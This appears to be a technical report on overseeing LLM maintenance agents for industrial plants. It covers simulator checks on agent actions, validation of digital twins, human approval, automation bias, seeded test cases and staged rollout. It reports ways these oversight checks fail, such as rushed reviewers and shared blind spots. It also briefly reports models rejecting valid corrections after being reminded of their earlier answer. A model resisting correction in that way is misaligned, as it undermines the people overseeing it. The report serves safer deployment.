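GPT-4.1-mini needed no retries on the mixing module. For GPT-4o-mini, the reported recovery rates imply that 45 of the 50 fault runs needed at least one correction and that 36 of those succeeded. The simulator could block bad settings, but its feedback did not always lead the model to good ones. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini kept switching on the main pump, and 71 of its 184 equipment activations were wrong. With the stuck cooling valve, none of the runs that needed a retry recovered.

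These success rates do not measure how many unsafe actions a simulator would let through in a real plant. The plant in the experiment was a simulation, and the researchers assumed that the twin represented it accurately. The monitoring software also identified the fault for the agent, and the twin could test actions only against faults that someone had already modelled.

The cause of the turbine's hot bearing is uncertain, so engineers would have to simulate each action under several possible causes. A lower load might be safe if the bearing is misaligned but not if it is losing oil. Unless the action is safe under every plausible cause, the agent should ask for evidence that rules out some causes.

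### When the simulator tests the wrong action

In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) had a language model turn operators' requests into settings for four virtual production lines that sort surgical instruments. Eight batches of candidate settings reached the simulator. Three contained an acceptable choice, two failed their throughput requirements, and two lacked complete evidence.

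The eighth batch came from a request that the model had mistranslated. The operator had asked for instruments other than scissors to have priority, but the model changed this to first come, first served. The simulator found no deviation from the priority rule because it was testing the changed rule. The settings were rejected only because their throughput was too low.

A similar mistake on the turbine would be to translate "reduce the load until Friday" as "reduce the load from Friday". The person approving the action should therefore see the simulated scenario next to the original recommendation. Ko and Lin also warn that several checks using the same biased simulator may all accept the same error. The simulations took 164 seconds on average and the whole process about ten minutes, which is fast enough for most maintenance decisions.

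### The one test on physical equipment

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used two small tabletop heaters. The agent had to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan blew on one of them to imitate a fault. The researchers compared the agent with PID control, the standard feedback method in industry.

| Equipment | Average error, GPT-3.5 | Average error, PID | Retries, GPT-3.5 | Mean time for the model to respond |
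|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | 1.03 degrees | 0.76 degrees | 59 | 34 seconds |
| Digital twin | 0.62 degrees | 0.21 degrees | 19 | 12 seconds |

PID control was more accurate than the agent on both the real heaters and their digital twin. The agent had more trouble with the real heaters because they kept changing temperature while the model worked out its answer, whereas the researchers could pause the twin. Bearings usually deteriorate more slowly than heaters change temperature, but someone may approve a maintenance action hours after the simulation. Software should check that the machine is still close to the simulated state before anyone acts.

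The experiment does not show that a twin can screen actions for real equipment. The researchers apparently built the twin after the first physical trials, to replace the heaters. The other three trials used a virtual plant, so none of the four tested the full loop on a physical machine.

The study gives a good reason to use a simulator instead of asking the language model what will happen. In one example, the heater's temperature should have risen by about half a degree between the third and thirtieth seconds. The language model predicted a rise of nearly four degrees, partly because its calculations ignored heat loss or used too large a time step.

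### Estimating whether a repair will cure the fault

A digital twin that simulates a repair needs an estimate of what the repair will change. Past repairs can provide one, but crews do not choose repairs at random. Engines that get a compressor wash, for example, tend to be in worse condition than engines that do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups could make washing look harmful.

Kirubanandan, in *Causal-Aware LLM Agents for PHM Co-Pilots*, a 2025 conference paper, tries to correct for this. GPT-4 Turbo proposes a repair, and software finds the 20 most similar past cases. For each case, a statistical model then estimates how much the repair changes the chance of resolving the fault:

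effect = [μ₁ + (T / e)(Y − μ₁)] − [μ₀ + ((1 − T) / (1 − e))(Y − μ₀)]

The outcome Y is 1 if the fault was resolved and 0 if it was not. T is 1 if the machine received the repair and 0 if it did not, and e is the estimated probability that a machine in that condition would receive it. The model's predictions with and without the repair are μ₁ and μ₀. The formula corrects these predictions using the actual outcome and gives more weight to cases where the crew made an unusual choice.

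Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, with enough cases, its average is reliable if either the predicted outcomes or the repair probabilities are right. The records must also include everything that influenced both the choice of repair and its result. If experienced technicians choose realignment after hearing an odd noise that nobody records, the formula cannot correct for the missing information.

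Kirubanandan did not test the approach on real repairs. The sensor readings came from C-MAPSS, the simulated turbofan data, which contain no maintenance. A language model therefore wrote the diagnoses, repairs and outcomes for the 10,500 "past" cases. The results measure how well the proposed repairs fit those invented outcomes:

- The average estimated effect was 0.695, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- For 14.31% of cases, the estimated effect was negative, meaning that the repair would make a cure less likely.
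- Compared with the past actions in similar cases, the average improvement was −0.011, or practically nothing.
- Only 0.21% of cases, about one in 500, had strong support from matching past cases.

The paper also reports that the agent's recommendations beat past actions by 0.700 in expected outcome, but this seems to be a mistake. The calculation uses −0.011 as the value of past actions, while the paper elsewhere reports −0.011 as the average difference between recommended and past actions. It cannot be both, and a difference of −0.011 gives no reason to prefer the agent.

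The idea could still be useful with real records. Kirubanandan cites earlier work on more than 4,000 maintenance contracts, in which a causal method produced better maintenance frequencies than ordinary prediction did. A plant could start by having the agent report how many similar machines have received the proposed repair and what happened to them. If only two machines have received it, the engineer should treat any estimated success rate as a guess.

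### Why maintenance is harder to simulate than control

The process-plant trials simulate ways of coping with a fault. More pump power can push liquid through a clogged pipe, but it does not clean the pipe. Similarly, the agent in *From Detection to Action* handled a fouled reactor by reducing its inlet flow, which kept the temperature safe but cut production. A maintenance simulator also has to predict the condition of the machine after a crew has worked on it.

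**Repairs may be imperfect.** The simplest models assume that a repair leaves a machine either "good as new" or "bad as old". *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment* (2024) more realistically assumes that maintenance reduces the machine's effective age by some amount. Suppose a repair reduces the effective age from 1,000 days to 200, and the failure rate rises in proportion to age. The expected number of failures over the next 90 days is then 5.4 times as high as for a new machine, so a simulator that assumed a perfect repair would badly underestimate the risk.

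The choice of repair model also affects the simulated failure risk. *Stochastic comparisons of imperfect maintenance models for a gamma deteriorating system* (Mercier and Castro, 2024) compares a model in which repair removes some recent damage with one in which it removes some recent ageing, including a case where both give the same expected deterioration at each maintenance date. Two models with the same average deterioration can give different failure risks, because failures come from machines that deteriorate much faster than average.

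**Maintenance work can introduce faults.** A digital twin of the realigned bearing will normally represent the job as done correctly, with every seal refitted and every bolt tightened properly. None of the simulators in these studies includes such mistakes. A plant could estimate how often they happen from its own records, for instance by counting how often a machine needs another repair within 30 days, although the original fault will have caused some of those repeat repairs.

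Two bearings with the same temperature and vibration today may fail months apart because of small differences in load, lubrication and material. The digital twin therefore has to simulate many possible futures, because a single one gives little information about the risk.

**The results of maintenance may take months to appear.** Engineers can compare a heater's predicted and actual temperatures within a minute, thousands of times a day. But they may have to wait half a year to find out whether a bearing repair lasted, and by then the load, the oil or the crew may have changed. They therefore have far fewer chances to find errors in a digital twin that simulates maintenance.

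### How a small error can reverse the decision

Suppose a repair costs 20,000 and a failure costs 300,000. To keep the example simple, it covers one decision period and ignores the later cost of a deferred repair. It also assumes that repairing now removes all risk of failure during the period. On expected cost alone, repair pays if:

p × 300,000 > 20,000, or p > 6.7%

where p is the probability of failure without the repair.

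If the simulator estimates p at 5%, the expected cost of waiting is 15,000, so the plant defers the repair. If the true probability is 10%, the expected cost of waiting is actually 30,000, and the plant should have repaired the machine. This error of five percentage points leads to the wrong choice and adds 10,000 to the expected cost. If the simulator estimated 40% when the true probability was 60%, the error would be four times as large, but the plant would still be right to repair the machine.

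The simulator's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. For this decision, the simulator has to be accurate near 6.7%, and its errors at 40% hardly matter.

An imperfect repair also changes the threshold. If the repair leaves a 2% chance of failure, from either the old fault or a new one, it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 8.7%. A simulator that models every repair as perfect would therefore recommend too many repairs.

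When the estimate is uncertain, it may be worth paying for more evidence. Suppose p is equally likely to be 3% or 12%. The average is 7.5%, so waiting has an expected cost of 22,500, and repairing at once for 20,000 is slightly better. But if an inspection could reveal which figure is right, the plant would wait at 3% and repair at 12%, at an average cost of 14,500. The inspection would therefore be worth up to 5,500.

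This calculation applies only to money. If a failure could injure someone, the action has to meet the safety limits before anyone compares costs.

### Validating the simulator for the decision

Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, explain that a model is valid only for a stated purpose, accuracy and range of conditions. For the turbine, the purpose might be to decide whether it can run until Friday at reduced load. The required accuracy might be 2 °C at the bearing's peak temperature, and the range might be loads from 60% to 100% with one grade of oil. A twin that predicts power output very accurately may still be useless for this decision.

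Engineers then compare the twin's predictions with measurements that they did not use to build it. A common measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(Σ(Pᵢ − Dᵢ)² / N)

where Pᵢ is a prediction, Dᵢ is the matching measurement and N is the number of pairs. This is a poor test of a safety limit on its own. If 99 predictions are exact and one is 20 °C too low, the RMSE is only 2 °C. The plant should also look at the largest underestimate, particularly near the limit.

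**Past data can disprove a twin more easily than confirm it.** *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that operating records can reveal some errors in a twin but cannot confirm its predictions about actions without strong assumptions. As with the compressor wash, operators choose actions for reasons that the records may not contain.

A simple version of their method shows how. Suppose a plant has had 100 hot-bearing alerts and cut the load in 30 of them, and the temperature then stayed within the limit in 24 of those 30. If the plant had cut the load all 100 times, anywhere from none to all of the other 70 cases might have succeeded. The overall success rate would therefore have been between 24% and 94%, before allowing for chance variation. A twin that predicts 99% is probably wrong, but the test can't show whether a prediction of 40% or 80%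 is more accurate, because both are within the range.

Cornish and colleagues applied a more refined method to a simulator of human physiology, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Engineers can narrow the range for a machine by running deliberate tests, such as slightly cutting the load on a healthy turbine.

Testing failure probabilities directly is much harder. Reliably distinguishing a 5% failure probability from a 10% one would take roughly 180 comparable cases, and the plant would have to leave all 180 machines unrepaired. It is more practical to validate parts of the simulator separately, such as its temperature predictions and wear rates, and to compare the damage it predicts with what crews find when they open a machine.

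*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that ignoring uncertainty can lead to unsafe decisions. Suppose a single run of the digital twin with the best estimates gives a peak temperature of 116 °C, below the turbine's limit of 120 °C. The engineers then run the twin 200 times, each time drawing the bearing clearance, oil condition, air temperature and sensor error from plausible ranges. If 18 runs exceed the limit, the estimated chance of a breach is 9%, and the plant should reject the action.

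Even with no breaches in 200 runs, the true chance of a breach could be as high as about 1.5%. That figure also depends on the chosen parameter ranges and on the model. If the twin leaves out a way for the bearing to overheat, more runs will not reveal it. Parameters that change together, such as air temperature and oil temperature, should vary together in the simulation.

The software should store the conditions under which engineers have compared the digital twin with real data. If a proposed action falls outside those conditions, the software should return "no verdict" and send the decision to an engineer. This would happen, for example, if someone proposed running the turbine at 45% load and the comparisons went no lower than 60%.

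The twin must be tested on combinations of variables, not only on each variable separately. For example, a plant may have tested it at full load in winter and at low load in summer, but not at full load in summer. The tests must also cover the fault. The plant most needs predictions when a machine is faulty, but years of data from a healthy turbine do not validate predictions for a misaligned bearing. Until the engineers have suitable data, for example from a test rig or similar machines, they can use the twin to help reject dangerous actions but should not approve continued running on the basis of its predictions.

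A twin also needs to be validated again as the machine changes. Mertens and Denil propose continually comparing the twin with operating data and re-estimating its parameters when the two diverge, and they demonstrate this method on a gantry crane. An obvious time to check is after a repair. Once the crew has realigned the turbine's bearing, a twin tuned to the old alignment will predict the wrong temperatures, so engineers should not use it to approve actions until they have updated it and compared it with new readings.

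## What human approval catches and what it misses

A recommendation can pass every rule and simulation and still be wrong in a way that only a person would notice. At authority level A1, someone has to approve it before the crew acts. How much protection this gives depends on who approves, what they can see and how much time they have.

### Who can stop a bad recommendation

Up to five people may have a chance to object after the turbine's hot-bearing alert and before anyone opens the bearing housing. The table shows a typical division of work, though on a small site one person may fill several roles.

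| Person | What they see | What they can competently reject | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring analyst | Live readings, trends and similar cases | A false alarm, a faulty sensor, or a diagnosis that does not fit the readings | The agent has dismissed the alert, so it never reaches the analyst |
| Reliability engineer | The manual, the FMEA and the machine's history | A wrong cause, a wrong action, or continued running without good evidence | The bearing is already damaged |
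| Planner | Outage dates, parts and crews | A date that misses the outage, or a job with no parts | The outage has passed |
| Permit issuer | Isolation points and other work nearby | Poor isolation, or two jobs that conflict | The turbine has already stopped for a needless job |
| Technician | The machine itself | The wrong machine, or a step that does not fit it | The housing is open |

Of the five people who sign a work order, only the analyst and the reliability engineer can properly judge the diagnosis. A permit issuer who sees their names will reasonably assume they have done so. The plant should state next to each signature what that person has checked.

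The last three people normally see only work orders, so they have nothing to reject if the agent recommends running the turbine until Friday or dismisses the alert. The recommendations that need the strongest evidence may therefore get the fewest reviewers. A plant can correct this by requiring a named engineer to approve any period of continued running and by telling the shift operators when that approval expires.

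### Experiments with technicians and plant staff

Löwhagen, Schwendener and Netland (2025) tested a troubleshooting chatbot with technicians who diagnose and fix problems in trains during manufacture and commissioning. The chatbot retrieved detailed technical information. The study covered 19 technicians and 143 tasks, according to a summary in *Using AI for Problem-Solving and Troubleshooting*, from the training website SkillsYouNeed. Technicians with the chatbot produced significantly more accurate solutions but completed about the same number of tasks.

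SkillsYouNeed describes the technicians as highly skilled, while Lukens and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that assistants help less experienced ones. Both could be true, since a skilled team also has newer members, who have more to gain. But they also have less knowledge with which to reject a wrong answer, so the technicians who benefit most on average may also be the most easily misled. A higher average score cannot show whether this is true, because it combines the errors the chatbot prevented with any it caused.

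Walker and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory studied how nuclear-plant staff responded to their tool for circulating water systems. They first demonstrated it for a few minutes at a utility's innovation event, where up to 24 people answered each question. When asked which experiment should come next, seven people chose testing whether more information would increase trust in the diagnosis, and five chose testing whether the diagnosis helps with decisions at all.

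Seven people with a combined 50 years of nuclear maintenance experience then tried the tool in remote sessions. Six correctly identified the diagnosis on the screen. Most said they verified it with a table of the readings that had most influenced the model, although some were confused about how the table related to other controls.

The participants received no wrong diagnoses, so the research shows what staff want to look at before they approve something, but not whether they would notice an error. The one misreading still matters because an approver who misreads a diagnosis cannot check it.

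### What people do with planted errors

In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) planted wrong advice in an experiment with eighteen volunteers. The volunteers operated a laboratory rig of vessels, sensors and pumps that imitates an industrial machine. They wore a headset that displayed the manual and a chat assistant based on a language model.

In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. The errors were plausible, but the relevant page of the manual, which was correct, appeared beside the chat.

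| Wrong instructions followed | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| One | 5 |
| Two | 2 |
| All three | 4 |

Eleven of the 18 volunteers (61%) followed at least one wrong instruction. With so few people, the true share could be from about 39% to 80%. Together, the volunteers followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%).

Volunteers who followed the assistant's planted errors got 69% of the steps right, compared with 94% for those who didn't. The planted errors account for only about half of that gap. One wrong step may have led to another, or these volunteers may have been less careful throughout. They also did worse in the two later tasks, when the assistant was always right.

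Having the correct page in view was not enough to stop volunteers from following the assistant's errors. Those who followed more errors had not spent noticeably less time looking at the manual. Rejc's count includes any who checked the manual and then followed the assistant anyway. In the fullest statistical model, neither familiarity with AI nor experience with such headsets clearly predicted who would follow the errors, but 18 people are too few to rule out a difference.

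The volunteers were new to the rig, so experienced technicians might catch more errors on machines they know, but technicians who are short of time might catch fewer.

Volunteers who reported more trust in the AI followed more wrong instructions. But Rejc used trust ratings given after the task, so catching an error may have lowered them. Answers to a second questionnaire, about trust in language models, had no clear relationship with the volunteers' behaviour. A plant will therefore learn more by recording what its approvers do than by asking how much they trust the agent.

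### Two measures of good judgement

When most recommendations are sound, an overall acceptance rate does not distinguish a good approver from a careless one. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), whose work Kim summarises, separate reliance on correct advice from self-reliance when the advice is wrong. For an approver who records a judgement before seeing the agent's advice, the two measures are:

corrections accepted = wrong judgements changed to match correct advice / all wrong judgements followed by correct advice

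correct judgements kept = correct judgements kept despite wrong advice / all correct judgements followed by wrong advice

Suppose a reliability engineer assesses 200 alarms this way. In 40 cases the engineer is wrong and the agent is right, and the engineer accepts 30 of the corrections (75%). In another 20 the engineer is right and the agent is wrong, and the engineer keeps 8 of the correct judgements (40%). The advice adds 30 correct decisions and removes 12, a net gain of 18.

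An engineer who accepted everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The net gain would be 20, slightly higher than the careful engineer's. But all 20 wrong recommendations would get through instead of 12, and one of the extra eight might be an instruction to keep running a failing bearing. A plant should therefore report both measures, with separate figures for dangerous recommendations.

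Neither measure helps when the engineer and the agent make the same mistake. If both blame the oil when the real fault is a misaligned bearing, approval will not catch the error, however carefully the engineer compares the two opinions.

### What research outside maintenance adds

Few experiments involve maintenance staff, so more general research has to fill the gaps. Much of it concerns automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own evidence should make them doubt it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a 2026 paper on language models, reviews some of this work and reports that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. It adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible, and that the model's tone stays the same from one subject to another.

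*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how people responded to advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been right in only about 64% of the trials, compared with 75% if they had always accepted the advice.

The experiment also compared several ways of displaying the advice. Richer displays changed how often people accepted it but did not help them tell good advice from bad, as the two conditions below show.

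| Condition | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| C4 | 77.4% | 64.6% |

Acceptance of both kinds of advice was eight to ten points higher in the second condition. A supplier could truthfully report that such a display made people more likely to follow correct advice, even though it also made them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

Other studies have had similar results. Kim cites a 2024 review in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. A specialist who has worked on one turbine for years may well do better than average, but the plant should measure this before relying on it.

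### Forty hours of review a day

Suppose an agent at a large site writes 120 recommendations a day and each takes 20 minutes to check. Twenty minutes is the low end of the range that practitioners gave O'Donncha and colleagues for manually reviewing an asset.

120 × 20 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

The plant would need five people reviewing recommendations for a full eight hours, or seven people for six hours each. A single analyst on an eight-hour shift would have four minutes for each recommendation.

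Suppose six of the 120 daily recommendations are bad, and an analyst catches 80% of them when spending 20 minutes on each recommendation but only 40% when spending four. The number of bad recommendations that get through rises from about one a day to nearly four. These catch rates are invented, but the finding about mental overload suggests that rushed reviews will miss more. Walker and colleagues also note that vigilance declines after about ten minutes of monitoring, so an analyst is unlikely to read the last recommendation of the day as carefully as the first.

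Requiring the full 20 minutes for each review creates a backlog if there are too few staff. Four people can finish 96 reviews a day, which leaves 24 unreviewed. After five days, 120 recommendations are waiting, and a new one will wait more than a day. If the bearing has three hours left, even a correct approval will come too late.

**Triage by consequence** gives more time to the recommendations that could do the most harm. A plant might divide the same 120 like this:

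| Worst credible result | Recommendations | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 12 | Two people, 20 minutes each | 8 |
| Moderate | 36 | One person, 10 minutes | 6 |
| Minor | 72 | One person reads 6 of them, 20 minutes each | 2 |
| Total | 120 | | 16 |

Two people could do this in a day, and the severe cases would get twice as much attention. But 66 recommendations would reach the crew without anyone reading them. If the software puts a dangerous recommendation in the wrong class, no one may review it. The plant should therefore sort recommendations by the type of action and the machine, never by the agent's own estimate of the risk.

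The saving also depends on how many recommendations fall in the severe class. Dismissing an alert on an important machine belongs in that class, and such dismissals may be common because most alerts are false. If 60 of the 120 recommendations were severe, reviewing those alone would take 40 hours. The plant would then have to hire more reviewers, limit the agent to fewer machines or reduce the number of false alerts.

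### Ways to improve each review

**Recording one's own judgement first** prevents the agent's answer from shaping the approver's first opinion and produces the data for the two measures of reliance. Walker and colleagues propose an experiment, which they had not yet run, in which staff enter a diagnosis before the software reveals its own. Its stated purpose is to build trust as the two diagnoses match more often, but a plant would also need to know what happens when they differ. A participant at the innovation event suggested a similar design.

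The main risk of having people record a judgement is that they will then defend it. The language models in Kim's tests rejected more valid corrections when reminded of their earlier diagnosis. People may do the same, though the tests are not evidence about people. Recording a judgement also takes time, so it makes most sense for severe cases.

Approvers need to see the raw evidence, because they can judge little more than the wording if they see only the agent's summary. But the volunteers on the laboratory rig had the correct page in front of them and still followed 39% of the errors. Explanations can make matters worse by increasing people's acceptance of advice whether or not it is correct, as in work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) that Kim cites.

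A better approval screen for the hot bearing could hide the agent's conclusion until the approver has entered the second thermometer's reading and the manufacturer's limit. This would make it harder to approve the advice without checking the evidence, but the design still needs testing with real staff.

The screen could also present the case against the recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that does this when the user's trust is high. It generates ten answers with reasons, recommends the most common answer and shows the reasoning behind a different one, if there is one. This method, like SafeLLM's comparison of several answers, cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time.

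A second approver helps only to the extent that the two people judge independently. If each misses 40% of bad recommendations and their errors are unrelated, 16% will get past both. If the second person trusts the first signature, the figure stays at 40%. Most pairs will fall in between, because they read the same evidence and may have had the same training.

The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. It also helps if the two know different things. For a recommendation to keep the turbine running, a reliability engineer and an experienced operator are probably a better pair than two analysts from the same monitoring centre. A second review of all 120 recommendations would bring the total review time to 80 hours a day, so most plants could do this only for severe cases.

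**Seeded test cases** are bad recommendations that the plant adds to the queue to measure how many its approvers catch. They should resemble real failures, such as a plan that isolates the turbine too late or cites an old procedure. Software must stop each test case from becoming a work order, even if everyone approves it.

One seeded case a day takes only 20 minutes to review. After 50 working days, a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness in the process, but if five analysts share the cases, ten each is too few to judge individuals. The score should reflect what reaches the final decision. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) does this by planting false information in a chatbot's answers and measuring how much it influences the work people submit.

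Seeding could also teach staff to distrust good advice. Among Rejc's volunteers who followed none of the errors, average trust fell from 2.98 to 2.17 on a five-point scale and had not recovered after two more tasks in which every instruction was correct. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), an experiment on cybersecurity advice, found that neither trust nor distrust lasted as long, and that trust varied with the quality of each answer. Staff should know that the plant uses test cases, and the software should identify each one immediately after the decision so that nobody blames the real agent for it.

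### A safeguard or a way to shift blame

People disagree about whether human approval makes a system safer or mainly provides someone to blame. Walker and colleagues give arguments that support both views.

One argument for human approval is that operators are responsible for safety and must therefore have the final authority. Approvers may also have information that the agent lacks, as they did when they overrode the Condition Insight Agent. People also catch errors. On the laboratory rig, the volunteers avoided 33 of the 54 wrong instructions, while an automatic system would have carried out all 54.

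Walker and colleagues point to decades of research suggesting that people are poor at monitoring automation and that experts lose their skills when they only watch. An analyst with four minutes per recommendation can do little more than sign it. After an accident, the employer can point to the signature, even though the employer set the workload, and the supplier can say that its product only gave advice. Meeting a legal duty of oversight would not by itself give the analyst more time.

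The earlier estimate of harmful failures assumed that people miss half of the dangerously wrong recommendations to carry on. That seems a reasonable guess, since Rejc's volunteers followed 39% of the wrong instructions and participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* accepted 61% of the wrong advice. However, neither group was approving maintenance work.

At that rate, approval halves the expected number of harmful failures. An independent trip that fails once in 100 demands reduces that number by a factor of 100 for faults it can detect. Approval is a useful but weak safeguard, so a plant should never remove a trip or an inspection because someone now signs the recommendations.

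Approval is also a weak check if nobody feels able to refuse. Three remarks at the innovation event suggested that staff saw AI as "coming to replace me", and people who fear for their jobs may hesitate to obstruct a system that management has just bought. A plant can reduce this pressure by making recommendations as easy to reject as to approve, and by letting the technician stop a job without first proving the agent wrong.

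The approval record should include the approver's name, how much time they had for the review, and which evidence they opened. If an analyst approved 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, the record would show an average of four minutes each, and investigators could ask the manager who set that workload to explain it.

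## Trial running in the plant and measuring the effect

A plant can first run the agent with no influence on the machines and then give it more influence in stages. This shows how the agent handles live data when sensors drop out, records arrive late and reviewers have other work, which tests on past cases and in simulators cannot show.

### Three stages

*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for sales-forecasting software in the drug industry, has a useful rule for such stages. Each step forward depends on evidence for the next use, however good the earlier results looked, and a component that fails an assessment can go back a stage. A maintenance version could have three stages in the plant:

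| | Shadow running | Low-consequence machines | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The agent works on live data, but nobody acts on its recommendations | Crews act only after a person has reviewed each recommendation | The agent covers more machines, and reviewers concentrate on severe cases |
| Entry conditions | The agent has passed the past-case tests and the gates, and can only read plant data | Shadow cases cover each kind of action, with no unexplained dangerous advice | The plant has an acceptable limit on harm for each kind of action, evidence of benefit and a tested way to switch off |
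| What staff record | Inputs, software versions, recommendation, and what the plant did instead | Also the reviewer's decision, review time and what the crew found | Also failures, stoppages, costs and seeded test cases |
| Who may stop it | The trial engineer or the shift supervisor | Anyone on the shift, including the technician | Anyone on the shift at any site |
| What sends it back a stage | Dangerous advice passes the gates, or the agent loses data without reporting it | Harmful advice reaches a crew, or reviewers fall behind | Missed faults exceed the agreed limit, or the plant loses a safeguard that the approval assumed |

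A low-consequence machine might be a cooling-water pump with a standby. Crews would try the agent's advice on such pumps while the turbine with the hot bearing stayed in shadow running.

*Phorecaster365* also recommends defining the users, products, time horizon, review rules and method of comparison before a pilot begins. A plant should add to this list the limits at which the trial will stop, because a team that has spent six months on a trial will find reasons to excuse a bad week. If the trial stops, only a named engineer who has investigated the cause should restart it.

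The plant also has to practise switching off the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, allows full deployment only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the old system. In maintenance, switching off the agent does not cancel the work orders it has already produced. Planners need a list of every open job that began with the agent, so that an engineer can review those jobs again before a crew starts them. The plant must also keep the old alarm rules in service so that it can return to them.

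### What shadow running can reveal

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, says that running an agent alongside the existing process exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations, and unreported correction work by staff. A test on past cases would not reveal this correction work, because somebody has already tidied the records.

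*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the benefit of shadow running when it tested upgrades to AI components that control robots and similar machines. Tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the detected problems, and shadow running found the other 40%. Unstable retries, in which the software repeats a failed step erratically, appeared only with live timing. The exact split probably does not carry over to maintenance, but an agent that waits on a slow historian could have the same retry problem.

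Shadow running is also the plant's best chance to see what happens when nobody follows the advice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a social services example in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process still decided who got help with rent. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. A plant can likewise track the machines that the agent would have repaired but the staff left alone. These machines are not typical of all those the agent would have repaired, since the staff will have fixed the obvious faults themselves. Even so, the plant should keep tracking them after the trial moves to its next stage, because it will have few such cases once crews start acting on the advice.

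When the agent and the staff disagree, two experts should judge the two recommendations without being told which came from the agent. The experts will be busiest in the first weeks, when many disagreements turn out to come from errors in the data.

A plant cannot ignore a credible warning that a machine is about to hurt someone, even if acting on it would affect the trial's results. One engineer outside the normal review should see severe warnings immediately and check them against the raw readings. If the engineer acts on a warning, the plant records the case as acted on and excludes it from the comparison.

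At 30 alerts a week, a plant would collect 300 shadow cases in ten weeks. That period should include a start-up and a planned stop, because advice that is safe during steady running can be wrong during either.

### What a trial without harm proves

Suppose reviewers find no harmful recommendation in n cases. The true rate may still be above zero. If each recommendation has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

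(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 cases is harmful, the plant can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful cases is below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against treating a technique as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A single harmful case in n cases raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the plant would need about 475 cases to support a rate below 1%.

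These numbers are large for a single plant. If an agent recommends continued running 100 times a year, as in the earlier illustration, 300 cases take three years to collect and 3,000 take thirty. The plant could pool its cases with other sites that run the same version of the agent on the same type of machine. Otherwise it has to rely on independent safeguards, such as the turbine's trip, for the remaining protection.

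The bound is also too low if the cases do not meet its assumptions:

- **Repeated alarms.** Suppose the 300 cases are 20 alarms from each of 15 pumps, with a correlation of 0.5 between alarms from the same pump. They are then worth about 29 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 10%.
- **Unnoticed harm.** If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful recommendations, the bound doubles to 2%.
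- **Mixed advice.** If 270 of the cases are oil checks and 30 are recommendations to keep running, the bound for continued running is about 10%.

Comparisons with the existing staff also need care. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that people who use the rule of three may compare figures calculated in different ways. Suppose the agent gave no harmful advice in 300 cases and the plant's analysts gave one harmful recommendation in 200. The agent's upper bound is 1%, which should be compared with the analysts' upper bound of 2.4%. Comparing it with their observed rate of 0.5% would make the analysts seem safer.

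An upper bound is the wrong number for a cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) argues that deliberately cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later, and that it is better to combine trial results with existing knowledge. If the graded past cases and the trial together suggest a rate of 0.2%, a plant that used an upper bound of 1% would overstate the expected harm fivefold and might keep a worse routine. The bound is still the right figure for deciding whether the trial has run long enough.

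### Why a repair hides the effect of the advice

If a crew realigns the turbine's bearing on the agent's advice and the turbine runs for another year, the advice may have prevented a failure, or the bearing may have lasted the year without the repair. No one can observe both outcomes, so records show only how each machine fared with the maintenance it received, not how it would have fared with more or less. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) builds its method around this problem.

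As with the compressor washes, a simple comparison of machines with and without advice can be badly misleading. Suppose a plant has 100 worn machines and 100 sound ones. The advice cuts yearly failures among the worn machines from 30% to 20% and makes no difference to the sound ones, which fail 5% of the time. Staff use the agent on 80 of the worn machines and 20 of the sound ones:

| | Worn machines | Sound machines | Expected failures |
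|---|---|---|---|
| With advice | 80, at 20% | 20, at 5% | 17 of 100 |
| Without advice | 20, at 30% | 80, at 5% | 10 of 100 |

The useful advice appears to increase failures by 70%. If staff used the agent mainly on sound machines, useless advice would look good in the same way.

A plant has four practical ways to get a fairer comparison.

| Method | How it works | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
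| Inspection findings | The crew compares the opened part with wear limits set in advance | The defect may be real but harmless until the next outage |
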